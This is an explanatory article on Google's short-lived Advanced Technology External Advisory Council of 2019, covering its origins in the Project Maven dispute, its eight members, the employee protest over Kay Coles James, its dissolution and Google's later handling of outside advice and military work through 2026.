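# Google's external AI advisory council (ATEAC) and its collapse in 2019

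## What the council was and how Google set it up

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), eight outsiders who were to advise the company on hard questions about artificial intelligence. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew four days later. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Almost 2,500 employees signed it, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

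### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The council grew out of a dispute about military work. Google held a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI. According to VentureBeat (2019), Google supplied TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, and reportedly planned a surveillance system in which an analyst could click on a building, a vehicle, a person or a crowd and see everything associated with it. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project. VentureBeat reported that dozens of others resigned, while Business Insider put the number at a dozen. In 2018 Google chose not to renew the contract.

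That June, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles, which set out what the company's AI should do and which uses it would not pursue. Seven principles cover social benefit, bias, safety testing, accountability to people, privacy, scientific standards and how others may use the technology. Google also made more concrete commitments about what it would not do, including using AI to develop weapons, as Reuters (2019) noted. Statt's *Google creates external advisory board to monitor it for unethical AI use* quotes another, against technology that might violate "internationally accepted norms". But Google revised the Principles in February 2025, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports an agreement that makes Google's Gemini model available to the Pentagon for "all lawful use", including in classified settings.

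In December 2018 Google described the internal review process it had built to apply its general AI Principles to specific cases. A "responsible innovation" team first assessed new projects, products and deals. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided technical knowledge, and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases. Google said it had carried out more than 100 reviews by then. Most cases fit the Principles, but Google had modified a few and held some back, including a general-purpose face recognition service that outside developers could have built into their own products.

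In the same post, Google promised an external advisory group of experts from several disciplines to complement its internal process. The plan was therefore public more than three months before Google named the council's members.

### Earlier outside advisers

Google had taken outside advice before. In 2014 the European Court of Justice gave people in the European Union a right to ask search engines to remove certain links about them, the "right to be forgotten", and Google appointed an advisory council on how to comply. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, later a member of ATEAC, sat on it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014), two of its ten members were Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its chief legal officer, David Drummond, so it was at best partly external. It had advantages that ATEAC would lack: a single court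 ruling to interpret, and a plan to hold consultations across Europe and take contributions from governments, the press and data protection groups.

Outsiders knew much less about the ethics board that Google set up when it bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, also in 2014. The day after ATEAC's launch, Shead (2019) noted in the Forbes article *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* that this older board was still "shrouded in mystery". The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul* (2019) reported that Alphabet had recently disbanded the independent review panel at DeepMind Health, DeepMind's medical arm, shortly after the panel urged DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google.

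Compared with that record, Google was more open about ATEAC, naming all eight members on the first day. This also allowed its employees to object to them within the week.

### Members, term and powers

Walker (2019), Google's head of global affairs, announced the council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google (2019) published longer biographies of the members.

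| Member | Post in March 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics and privacy |
| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa | Applied and computational mathematics |
| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor, University of Bath | Psychology and AI; AI ethics |
| William Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Diplomacy; former US deputy secretary of state |
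| De Kai | Professor, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Machine translation, language and music technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor, University of Oxford | Philosophy of information and digital ethics |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company | Industrial engineering and unmanned systems |
| Kay Coles James | President, Heritage Foundation | Public policy; posts in federal, state and local government |

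Five of the eight were academics, and Walker introduced only two, Bryson and Floridi, as experts in ethics. Critics objected mainly to James, for her views and those of her think tank, and to Gibbens, for her work on military drones. Google seems to have recruited the members one by one. Floridi said he had not known in advance who the others would be, and Bryson has described an email that "finally revealed" the names. She paid little attention at first, but when the controversy broke out on social media, she asked about the members she did not already know.

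Walker said the council would consider "some of Google's most complex challenges that arise under our AI Principles", such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It was to serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, which Reuters expected at the end of the year. It also encouraged members to share generally useful lessons in their other work. Members would speak for themselves and not for their institutions. Walker called this the "inaugural" council, so he presumably expected others to follow.

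The announcement gave the council no power over any product. Walker wrote only that its perspectives would "inform our work". He did not say which of the three internal review groups would receive the advice, whether Google would have to answer it, or whether members could see a product before its release. Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* stated that the council had no veto. Yet the same article called it a check on the company's decisions, and Statt thought Google wanted the public to see "a kind of independent watchdog". Readers of the coverage could easily have expected a stronger council than Walker had described.

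The claim that the members were unpaid comes only from Piper and is less certain than later retellings suggest. Piper (2019), in the Vox article *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, called a seat on the council "an unpaid, toothless position", and repeated the phrase in a second Vox article, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Neither Walker's announcement nor Google's biographies mention pay. The claim is plausible, given how little time Google was asking for.

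### The planned review of face recognition

The best evidence of what the council would have done comes from *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post Bryson wrote in the weeks after the dissolution. Google had drafted a face recognition policy internally, and the members were to "stress test" it at their first meeting. As informed outsiders, they would spend a day looking for what the draft had missed. Bryson was ready to ask whether the policy covered only faces or also the other signals software can use to learn about people, such as their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, the way they hold a pen on a tablet, and what they write.

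Face recognition was a sensible first subject. Google was already holding back its face recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions, and Bryson found the people she spoke to there "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. But Google had set at least this first agenda item itself, which was slightly at odds with Walker's statement on stage at the launch, reported by Reuters, that he wanted to sit down with the members and "see what agenda they want to set". The agendas for the other three meetings may have been open.

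Bryson also wrote in passing that the day on face recognition was at least a quarter of the time Google expected to get from the members. That implies a small commitment of at most four days per member, which matches four one-day meetings. Eight members would give at most 32 person-days for the year, or 28 after Acquisti left. Her remark was informal and may leave out reading time, but it is the only figure from anyone inside the arrangement.

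Google's internal groups had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018, about six months after the Principles appeared. Four eight-hour days of meetings would have given the council 32 hours, or about 19 minutes per case if it had tried to look at 100 of them. That was far too little time to act as a watchdog over Google's AI work. The schedule was better suited to the job Bryson describes. Eight well-prepared people can reasonably criticise one draft policy in a day, so four such days might have improved four policies, though nothing in the council's design obliged Google to act on the criticism.

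### Why these eight

Google did not explain its choices when it announced them. Irina Raicu, who directed the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained about this in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, and thought more context might have changed the discussion that followed. The fullest account of the criteria is second-hand, from Bryson, who reports that Google named four. It wanted people who knew things the company did not know or do in-house. It wanted broad diversity, with nobody standing for a particular class of people. Members were to be forceful and clear, and to say exactly what they thought, whatever the political consequences. They also had to be able to sit at a table, listen with respect and change their minds.

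The third criterion partly explains the trouble, because a company that looks for outspoken people will find people who have already spoken publicly on subjects its own staff care about. Bryson believed that Google had assembled "exactly the advisory council they wanted". Her account, published after the collapse, is sympathetic, since she had accepted a seat and regretted the loss of the council, but it fits the list of names.

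Bryson also concluded from the criteria that ATEAC was an advisory council and not an ethics board. In her view, there was no more reason for every member to know about ethics than about machine learning or law, because the point was to bring together people with different knowledge and life experience. Others have not accepted the distinction, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, count ATEAC among the cases that show how hard such boards are to design. Much of the later quarrel depends on which description is right. A member's moral views were part of her qualification for a seat on an ethics board, whereas on a panel of critics for draft policies, a member whom most of Google's staff thought badly wrong might still notice something they had missed. Bryson is right about the name and the powers, but Walker himself called the AI Principles "an ethical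 charter" and asked the council to consider problems arising under them, so the press did not invent the ethical purpose.

Journalists offered a more political explanation. Statt wrote on the first day that Google appeared to have chosen the members partly to please the Republican Party, and perhaps to influence future AI legislation. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) suggested that the council, and the inclusion of James and Gibbens, "may in fact" have been a way to appease right-wing critics. Bloomberg added a commercial motive, writing that the council would help Google answer its critics while it pursued lucrative cloud-computing deals. It also wrote that the council's troubles might lose Google military contracts.

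Google was under pressure from conservative politicians, who were accusing it of bias against them in search results and on YouTube, though without proof, as Bloomberg noted. President Trump had also criticised its withdrawal from Project Maven. MIT Technology Review pointed mainly to a meeting between Pichai and Trump at about the time of the launch. Trump tweeted afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military", and that the two had discussed "political fairness". The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* reports that some employees who defended James's appointment saw it in a similar way, arguing that the council was probably "a political creation" and therefore needed conservative input.

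This remains conjecture. The meeting shows that Pichai was trying to mend relations with the White House that spring, but not that anyone picked an adviser for that reason. Google had announced its plan for an outside group the previous December. The contract theory is weaker because Google had dropped out of the bidding for a huge Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, as GZERO Media reported at the time, so it cannot have picked an adviser to win that particular contract.

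A tweet Bryson posted on the day of the launch is better evidence than the meeting. She wrote that she had pressed Google before about some of its associations, and that Google said it needed diversity to be "convincing to society broadly", the Republican Party for instance. She was a council member reporting what the company had told her, before the controversy had given anyone much reason to revise the story. Her account supports a milder version of the political theory, in which Google wanted advice that conservatives would also trust. It does not show that Google was doing the White House a favour or seeking contracts, and it is compatible with the four criteria. Viewpoint diversity, the inclusion of people who disagree politically or morally, can improve both the advice a company gets and its public relations.

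Bryson guessed at a more mundane motive. She told O'Brien and Lerman, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that companies like Google worry about liability and want to be able to show themselves and the public that they tried to build their products properly before releasing them. Statt asked Google about the selection process on the day of the announcement, and Bloomberg asked the company for comment the following week. Neither had received a reply by publication.

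## The objections to Kay Coles James and Dyan Gibbens

Google had not said publicly why it chose the council's eight members, so employees who objected to Kay Coles James had to argue against a reason they had heard indirectly. On 1 April 2019, a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter on Medium, and Gizmodo reprinted it in full.

### The open letter's argument

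The employees first objected to James's record, calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They wrote that her record "speaks for itself", but quoted none of it in the text. They argued that by choosing her, Google had put closeness to power above the wellbeing of trans people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants, and had gone against its own stated values.

The employees then addressed the only defence of James's appointment they had heard. "The person who took credit for appointing James", they wrote, had said that she was on the council to ensure "diversity of thought". They did not name this person, so we have only their word for the remark, although it fits Walker's promise of "diverse perspectives". They accused the person of turning the language of diversity into a weapon. Presumably they meant that companies normally use the word "diversity" for including groups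 that others have shut out, and that someone at Google was using it to include an opponent of those groups' legal protections.

The employees also wrote that appointing James "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that hers is "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion". The claim of endorsement is weak, because Walker had said that members would speak for themselves, and Google could hardly endorse the views of eight people it had picked for their differences. But inviting someone to advise does imply that they are worth hearing, and the employees denied that James was, at least on this subject.

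Their reason was that the harms of AI fall unevenly and "follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion". Some of their examples were errors, such as software that does not recognise trans people, "hear" more feminine voices or "see" women of colour. Others were systems that do harm when they work as intended, by extending police surveillance, profiling immigrants or automating weapons. An employee who helped to draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that the people AI fails are the same people Heritage's policies were "already aiming to harm". In October 2017, according to PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019), critics found that some of Google's own language software gave negative scores to phrases such as "I'm homosexual" and "gay bar".

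The employees concluded from this that Google should put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making". Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, that staff had already been asking the company to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI, and that Google had done the opposite. Google could not have met the demand simply by replacing James, because it had decided that no member should represent a particular class of people.

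The employees formally asked Google only to remove James. They did not ask it to close the council, and they did not mention Dyan Gibbens.

### What James and Heritage had said

The letter pointed readers to several of James's tweets. Kowitt and CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* identify one of the subjects as her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill in Congress to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. GLAAD's *Kay Coles James*, a profile by an LGBTQ advocacy group, gives the fullest version of her tweet about the act. She called the bill "anything but equality" and said it would force businesses and charities to close, bring politics into medicine and weaken parents' rights. She also wrote that it would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males".

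PinkNews dates that tweet to 21 March, five days before Google announced the council. The day before the tweet, James had written about a United Nations commission on the status of women, arguing that "if they can change the definition of women to include men", they could erase efforts to empower women. According to The Verge, employees on Google's internal message boards also cited a recent tweet in which she said that "powerful nations" were pushing "the radical redefining of sex".

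Heritage was campaigning against the same bill that month. *H.R. 5 Is No Act of Equality* (Kao, 2019), a Heritage report published the day before the council's launch, argued that the bill would let the federal government punish doctors, parents, businesses and charities that disagreed with its view of sexual orientation and gender identity. *The Inequality of H.R. 5* (Heritage Foundation, 2019), published on 31 March, the day before the open letter, predicted that the law would force doctors to act against their consciences, compel people to use others' preferred pronouns and "destroy women's and girls' sports". James's tweet was close to a summary of these reports. Walker's assurance that members did not speak for their institutions therefore meant little in James's case, since she and Heritage held the same position on this subject.

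The evidence on immigration is thinner, because neither CNN nor Kowitt names a tweet on the subject among those the employees cited. PinkNews does quote an undated tweet in which James said that "thousands of illegal aliens, dangerous criminals, drug smugglers and sex traffickers" were crossing the border every day. In a Heritage Foundation (2019) statement of 14 February, she complained that a spending bill fell short of what was needed to secure the border. The Heritage Foundation's *Kay Coles James* (2019) records that she also criticised President Trump's declaration of a national emergency there the next day, calling the bill and the declaration together "an unacceptable resolution to a genuine national crisis".

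These statements support much of the employees' description, if "anti-trans" and "anti-immigrant" refer to the policies she backed. James opposed a law that would have protected LGBTQ people from discrimination, referred to trans women as men, and spoke of people crossing the border largely as a criminal threat. Some of her critics claimed more than the statements show. The employee who spoke to MIT Technology Review said that James "denies trans people exist", and The Verge reported that another wrote on an internal board that, to people like James, "some of our colleagues either do not or should not exist". The quoted tweets don't suggest that anyone should not exist. The two sides disagreed, in part, about whether calling a trans woman a man amounts to denying that trans people exist.

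After Google dissolved the council, James (2019) replied in the Washington Post with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, accusing the employees of "name-calling and character assassination". She wrote that they had called her anti-immigrant, anti-LGBTQ and a bigot, which she found odd because she was "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation". In 1961, aged 12, she was one of two dozen black children who helped to desegregate a junior high school in Richmond, where white pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. The employees' hostility reminded her of that intolerance. She also regretted that the other council members could no longer question her about any contradiction they might see between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family".

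Her history is a serious answer to a charge of personal bigotry, but not to the open letter, which mainly attacks her public positions and never uses the word "bigot". In the article, James neither defended nor withdrew those positions, and did not discuss the claim that AI does most harm to the groups concerned. She attributed the protest to employees who "didn't want a conservative voice advising the company". The letter does not mention conservatism, and the employee who helped draft it had already said that James was more than just a conservative voice.

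According to the article, Heritage relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and reports that Google suppressed conservative views worried James. She took the invitation to join the council as a sign that the company wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly.

### Heritage's position on climate change

Vox wrote that employees had signed the petition over James's comments about trans people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The petition doesn't mention the climate, so the second objection must have come from elsewhere. Employees on Google's internal boards called Heritage "amazingly wrong" on climate policy, among other subjects. According to The Verge's *The problem with AI ethics*, researchers at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and leading universities also complained that James and Heritage sponsored climate change denial.

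MIT Technology Review said more narrowly that Heritage opposes regulating carbon emissions. The difference matters because a person can accept climate science and still oppose a particular regulation. Either position fit poorly with that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which called climate change "one of the most significant global challenges of our time" in its annual report for 2018. But a company's advisers need not agree with its annual report, and the better argument is about competence. The council would have judged technical evidence, such as how often a face recognition system fails and for whom, and someone who rejects well-established science on one subject may judge evidence poorly on another. That would be a strong objection if James herself had denied the science. The employee who helped draft the letter accused her of endorsing "anti-climate-change, anti-science positions",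 but the MIT Technology Review article reporting this quotes nothing she had said about the climate.

### How many people signed

Bloomberg reported that more than 500 staff had signed the letter by late morning on 1 April. CNN gave the organisers' figure as more than 900 employees by midday, but this may include outsiders, as MIT Technology Review counted only 855 Google employees and 143 other people by 5:30 pm Eastern time. The Verge reported more than 1,600 employees by the end of the next day. On 4 April the organisers claimed over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters, according to Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019). A later copy, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), gives 2,476 employees.

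The outside supporters included several prominent critics of the technology industry, among them Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, founders of the AI Now Institute at New York University.

The 2,476 signatures equalled about 2.5% of Alphabet's 98,771 full-time employees at the end of 2018. The share of Google's own staff was somewhat higher, because the headcount includes Alphabet's other companies. It is unknown how many of the remaining employees agreed with the letter. Some defended the appointment internally, and some may have agreed with the letter but stayed silent. An organiser who spoke to CNN asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. The signatures do not show that most of Google's staff found James unacceptable, but there were many for a complaint about one seat on an advisory panel, and more than half as many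 as on the letter against Project Maven.

### Dyan Gibbens and military drones

Critics objected to Gibbens's line of work. Google described her as a graduate of the US Air Force Academy who had managed engineering and logistics for Air Force One and the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone. Since 2013 she had led Trumbull, which Google said worked on automation, data and "environmental resilience in energy and defense". MIT Technology Review described Trumbull as a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. Bloomberg reported that Gibbens and her co-founders had previously worked on US military drones.

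Google's Maven contract ended in March 2019, according to CNN, and the company named Gibbens, a drone executive, to advise it that same month. Employees who believed they had won the argument about military AI could reasonably wonder whether Google was reopening it.

It is less clear how many people campaigned against Gibbens. Piper wrote in Vox on 3 April that both James and Gibbens were "the subject of petitions calling for their removal". Android Authority's *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess* repeated this but noted that Vox had given no source for the calls to remove Gibbens. Bloomberg reported that "some AI experts and activists" wanted her off the council but mentioned no petition. Vox's article the next day described only the petition against James, and said that the choice of Gibbens had "reopened old divisions" over military AI. A separate petition against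 Gibbens therefore cannot be confirmed. Most likely, people called for her removal on social media and Vox's first article counted those calls as a petition.

The case for including Gibbens was also stronger than the case for James. Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons but had not ruled out all military work, so it would have to decide which military projects counted as weapons work. Someone who had managed a military drone programme would know things about that distinction that a philosopher or a mathematician would not. But the head of a company that sells to the defence industry has a stake in what Google decides. Google could have dealt with this conflict of interest by keeping her out of discussions of military contracts. That would not have worked for James, because her critics objected to her views.

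### Whether the council needed James

A source told Axios that Google had intended to keep James because it wanted to hear a range of voices and draw on her free-market outlook. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* similarly argued that she would have brought balance to a left-leaning industry.

Bryson, a fellow council member and self-described liberal, also defended James's inclusion, though she had no sympathy with Heritage. She told O'Brien and Lerman that political diversity on the panel made sense, and she rejected the suggestion that it was for show: "I just don't think Google is that stupid." She did not vouch for James herself, and when someone on Twitter questioned the appointment, she answered that she knew "worse about one of the other people", whom she did not name. Bryson argued that the council was there to think differently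 from Google, and that reviewers who share the assumptions of a policy's drafters are likely to miss the same things. She also claimed that everyone would be less safe without the council's first meeting, especially the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked the council.

The general argument is sound, but the claim about safety is a guess, since nobody knows what the meeting would have produced. The argument also doesn't justify choosing James in particular. Google's biography of her lists long experience in government but no work on technology. A conservative specialist in privacy or technology law could have supplied both a free-market outlook and knowledge of the subject.

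Finding a conservative whom the letter's signatories would accept might have been harder than this suggests. Conservative leaders commonly opposed the Equality Act, which Democrats in Congress had proposed. A rule against anyone who opposed it would have excluded many of the people Google hoped to convince, though a narrower rule against people who publicly deny that trans women are women would have excluded fewer. The employees never said which rule they meant. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson pointed out that Trump's allies had later criticized James, and that her successor at Heritage spoke of "institutionalizing Trumpism". Google may have picked one of the more moderate conservatives available, though it could not have known this in 2019.

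Whether James's views on trans people and immigrants could be separated from her advice on AI depends on the question before the council. They would have mattered little to a discussion of how long Google should store images of faces. On whether to sell face recognition to governments, her commitment to limited government might have made her a useful sceptic, while her position on the border might have inclined her to support the sales. Her views would have mattered more if the council had been reviewing a policy on software that sorts faces by gender. If such a system labels a trans woman as male, the letter's signatories would call that an error, whereas someone who thinks the definition of women excludes her might call it correct. The council would have had to agree on what counted as an error before it could discuss the system's error rate. In that case, the employees were right that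 her views could not be separated from her advice.

This does not prove that James's presence would have done harm, since she would have been one of eight members of a council without a veto. The rest of the membership was a more serious problem, because Google's biographies credit no member with work on how AI affects trans people or immigrants. The company had widened the range of opinion about these groups without adding anyone chosen for knowledge of their situation, which is a poor way to test a policy even by Bryson's standard.

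Bryson also leaves out the harm the appointment did to Google as an employer. The organiser who spoke to CNN, a Google engineer, was "very disappointed" rather than angry, and had "used to really feel that Google had the backs of trans employees". Google damaged that trust by announcing the appointment, before James had given it any advice.

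## How the council ended and what followed inside Google

### From 26 March to 4 April

People began criticising the appointments on Twitter on 26 March, the day Google announced them. According to Know Your Meme's *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019), an entry on a user-written site, a post mocking the choice of a drone executive and the president of Heritage got about 1,200 retweets in two days. Bryson tweeted that same day that she knew "worse" about another member than about James. She presumably meant to defend a mixed council, but she revealed that she had doubts about at least two of its other members. The thread later disappeared.

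Alessandro Acquisti withdrew on Saturday 30 March. He wrote on Twitter that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe the council was "the right forum for me to engage in this important work". He mentioned neither James nor Gibbens and did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The employees published their open letter two days later, so he cannot have been answering it, though he may well have seen the criticism on Twitter. His reference to rights and inclusion suggests he had James in mind, but these are also common subjects in AI ethics. Common Dreams (2019) presented his departure as a response to pressure on members to step down in protest, though he did not give that reason.

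The open letter appeared on Monday 1 April. Floridi criticised James's appointment on Facebook on Wednesday 3 April, and Vox reported the same day that the council was falling apart. On Thursday 4 April Google told Vox that it was ending the council and added a short statement to the top of Walker's original announcement.

### Who left and who stayed

Acquisti is the only member known to have resigned, and the Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post, *Google scraps artificial intelligence ‘ethics board’ days after it was formed*, also counted one resignation. Some accounts suggest there were more. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) attributed the closure partly to "high-profile resignations", and Futurism wrote that panellists "started to resign".

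Floridi came closest to following him. He called the decision to ask for James's advice a "grave error", hoped that she would resign, and said he had recommended that Google remove her. The Register quoted him as saying that, if neither happened, he should stay and "help support the voice of reason and knowledge". He thought he might have to resign later if he made no difference, but was not convinced that he should do so before trying.

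Bryson stayed for a similar reason, though she was more willing to trust Google. She told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to persuade James in meetings. She told the Telegraph that she "couldn't imagine" Google had chosen some of the members without a good reason, as quoted in Adams's *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*. People on Twitter criticised her harshly for staying.

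In an interview that week for the South China Morning Post's *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*, De Kai warned that people would soon be able to build "fleets of armed AI drones" and complained that universities taught engineers too little about human consequences. The article does not mention the dispute over James. The Register asked all the members for comment after the closure, but neither its article nor the other coverage cited here quotes Bah, Burns or Gibbens.

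### Google's alternatives

Google could have kept James, removed her, rebuilt the council or closed it.

Google would have had to defend keeping James to employees who were already angry, some of whom had reason to feel vulnerable. Fortune (2019) reported that trans and queer staff in particular had become targets of harassment after an earlier dispute over a memo by the engineer James Damore about the company's gender gap. More council members might also have left. But the protest may have been past its peak. About 1,600 employees signed the open letter in its first two days and about 700 in the next two. The petition could not stop the council's eight outside members from meeting, and both of the members who had spoken publicly about James were willing to serve with her.

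Removing James would have met the open letter's only formal demand and followed Floridi's advice. But Google had apparently chosen her to help win over conservatives, and it would have been dismissing her at employees' request while Republican politicians were accusing the company of bias. Google would have had to say which of her views disqualified her. People who wanted Gibbens gone would then have asked Google to remove her too, and future advisers would have known that Google's staff could get them removed.

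Rebuilding the council looks like the best of the four options. Google could have postponed the April meeting, published its reasons for choosing the members, and added people who knew how AI affects trans people and immigrants. This would have filled the most serious gap in the membership without expelling anyone. But it would have taken months out of a term that ended in December, and it might not have ended the protest. The organisers later thanked their supporters for their "unwillingness to compromise on hate", so they probably would not have accepted James even in a larger group.

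Closing the council was quick and spared Google from saying in public whether James's views were acceptable. It did little harm in the short run because no product or decision depended on the council. But Google lost the council's advice, and its reputation suffered with several groups. The Register thought the closure would do little to persuade people that the council had been more than a badly planned public relations exercise.

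Ending the council did not satisfy conservatives either. In her article of 11 April, James asked how Google could expect them to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". This sounded like a threat to withdraw political support, but her own think tank did not immediately act on it. The next day, Gonzalez (2019), in *Heritage Foundation President Unfairly Targeted by Google*, urged conservatives to resist the temptation to regulate technology companies, arguing that large firms would thrive under regulation.

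### Competing explanations of the closure

Google explained the decision in one sentence, saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted." It did not mention James, Acquisti or the open letter. Taken literally, the claim is doubtful, since seven members remained and nobody had prevented them from meeting. It makes more sense if Google wanted the council to reassure the public as well as to criticise draft policies. The council could still have criticised policies, but it could not have reassured the public after thousands of employees had denounced it.

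The protesters claimed credit for ending the council. "ATEAC is over, and we did this together", Googlers Against Transphobia wrote on Twitter. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who had signed the letter, called the campaign a demand for ethics centred on justice instead of "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". Critics use "ethics-washing" to mean visible ethics work that makes a company look responsible without placing real limits on it.

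Like the protesters, James believed their campaign had ended the council, but she didn't see that as a reason to celebrate. She wrote that Google had "given in to the mentality of a rage mob". Gonzalez, her colleague at Heritage, also blamed a mob. He correctly pointed out that some signatories worked at universities and other companies, though by the organisers' count they were a small minority.

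Bryson blamed Google's management. On 5 April she wrote that she had been waiting to see whether the company would stand by a difficult decision or correct it. She had not believed the people who told her it would simply give up. She had thought Google must have "some process for either communicating or improving decisions", and now conceded that those who called her naive were right. She told Forbes that Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". When Business Insider asked Google about this criticism, a spokesman sent its 4 April statement again.

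Bryson's account explains the most. The protest was the immediate cause of the closure, as James and the protesters both said, but Google had at least three other possible responses and tried none of them in public. It also seems to have been able to explain how it chose the members. By 9 April, when a Harvard health law site reposted her article, Bryson could list four criteria that Google said it had used. Publishing them in the first week might have calmed some of the staff, but it would not have persuaded people who thought no criterion could justify choosing James.

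### What Bryson thought was lost

After the council closed, Bryson asked people at Google who they thought she was and what they thought she could have done, because she thought their answers would show how realistic their plans had been. She concluded that the members would have given the company's face recognition policy an "excellent, well-informed" test, and might even have agreed on advice that Google could act on.

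She thought this mattered well beyond Google. She argued that governments decide what is legal, but technology companies learn about dangers first and cannot wait for the law before they respond. A company's internal policy therefore helps protect the public, and it does so less well if no outsider has tested it.

Later events only partly support her fear. In 2020 Google wrote that it had been the first major company to decide against selling general-purpose face recognition, so it had not released the product that worried people most. That decision does not cover the other signals she had meant to ask about, such as posture and speech. Nobody outside the company can say what the council would have changed.

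### Meredith Whittaker's job

Whittaker was both an outside critic and a Google employee who led the company's Open Research group. She was also one of six women who organised the November 2018 walkout, in which some 20,000 employees protested over Google's handling of sexual harassment. On 22 April 2019, less than three weeks after the council closed, she and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter that ten colleagues also signed.

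In the letter, Whittaker wrote that her role changed dramatically after Google said it would disband the council, and that to stay she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at AI Now (Kowitt, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*, 2019). She also said that her manager had blocked her transfer to another part of the company, according to Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019). Stapleton said she was demoted two months after the walkout, long before the council was public.

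A Google spokesperson replied that the company often gives employees new assignments as its needs change, and that "there has been no retaliation here". The spokesperson did not deny that Whittaker's job had changed. The timing fits Whittaker's account, since she had publicly opposed James's appointment, but it would also fit a reorganisation that managers had already planned, or a reaction to the walkout. Coverage at the time reported no independent finding that settled the matter. Whittaker left Google that July.

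### How Google took outside advice afterwards

In its closing statement, Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". Its later reports describe consultation in general terms. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), Google said it regularly sought feedback from "external experts, policymakers and civil society". A year later it said it had engaged with "external stakeholders around the world". Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) is a little more specific. In it, the company promised to develop more inclusive measures for its products with scientific and medical experts and groups that work with communities of colour. Google (2025) wrote that outside expertise helped it understand emerging risks and complemented its in-house work.

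This kind of consultation lets Google ask a doctor about a medical product and a civil rights group about a camera, without a public list of eight members for critics to attack. But readers of such descriptions cannot tell whom Google asked about a given product, what they advised, or whether the company followed the advice. ATEAC would at least have had known members and a published report.

Google continued to make decisions internally, much as it had before naming outside advisers. According to Google's summary of its review process, reviewers consult internal experts on subjects such as privacy and security, then decide whether to pursue an application.

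### Employee pressure since 2025

In February 2025 Google revised the AI Principles and dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version emphasises "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress". Google (2026) later said the update reflected its latest understanding of the technology's opportunities and risks. The change probably weakened the case of employees who opposed military work. In 2019 they could argue that Google was breaking its own stated values, but the company had now removed the pledge that best supported that argument on weapons.

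Employees tried again in April 2026, when news leaked that Google was discussing the use of its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees had written to Pichai, including over 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted the company to disclose its existing defence contracts and create a standing ethics board, which would include employees and evaluate military deals. The proposed board was more ambitious than ATEAC, which had no employee members and no assigned role in approving contracts. The request also suggests that Google had not replaced ATEAC with anything these employees regarded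 as a standing check.

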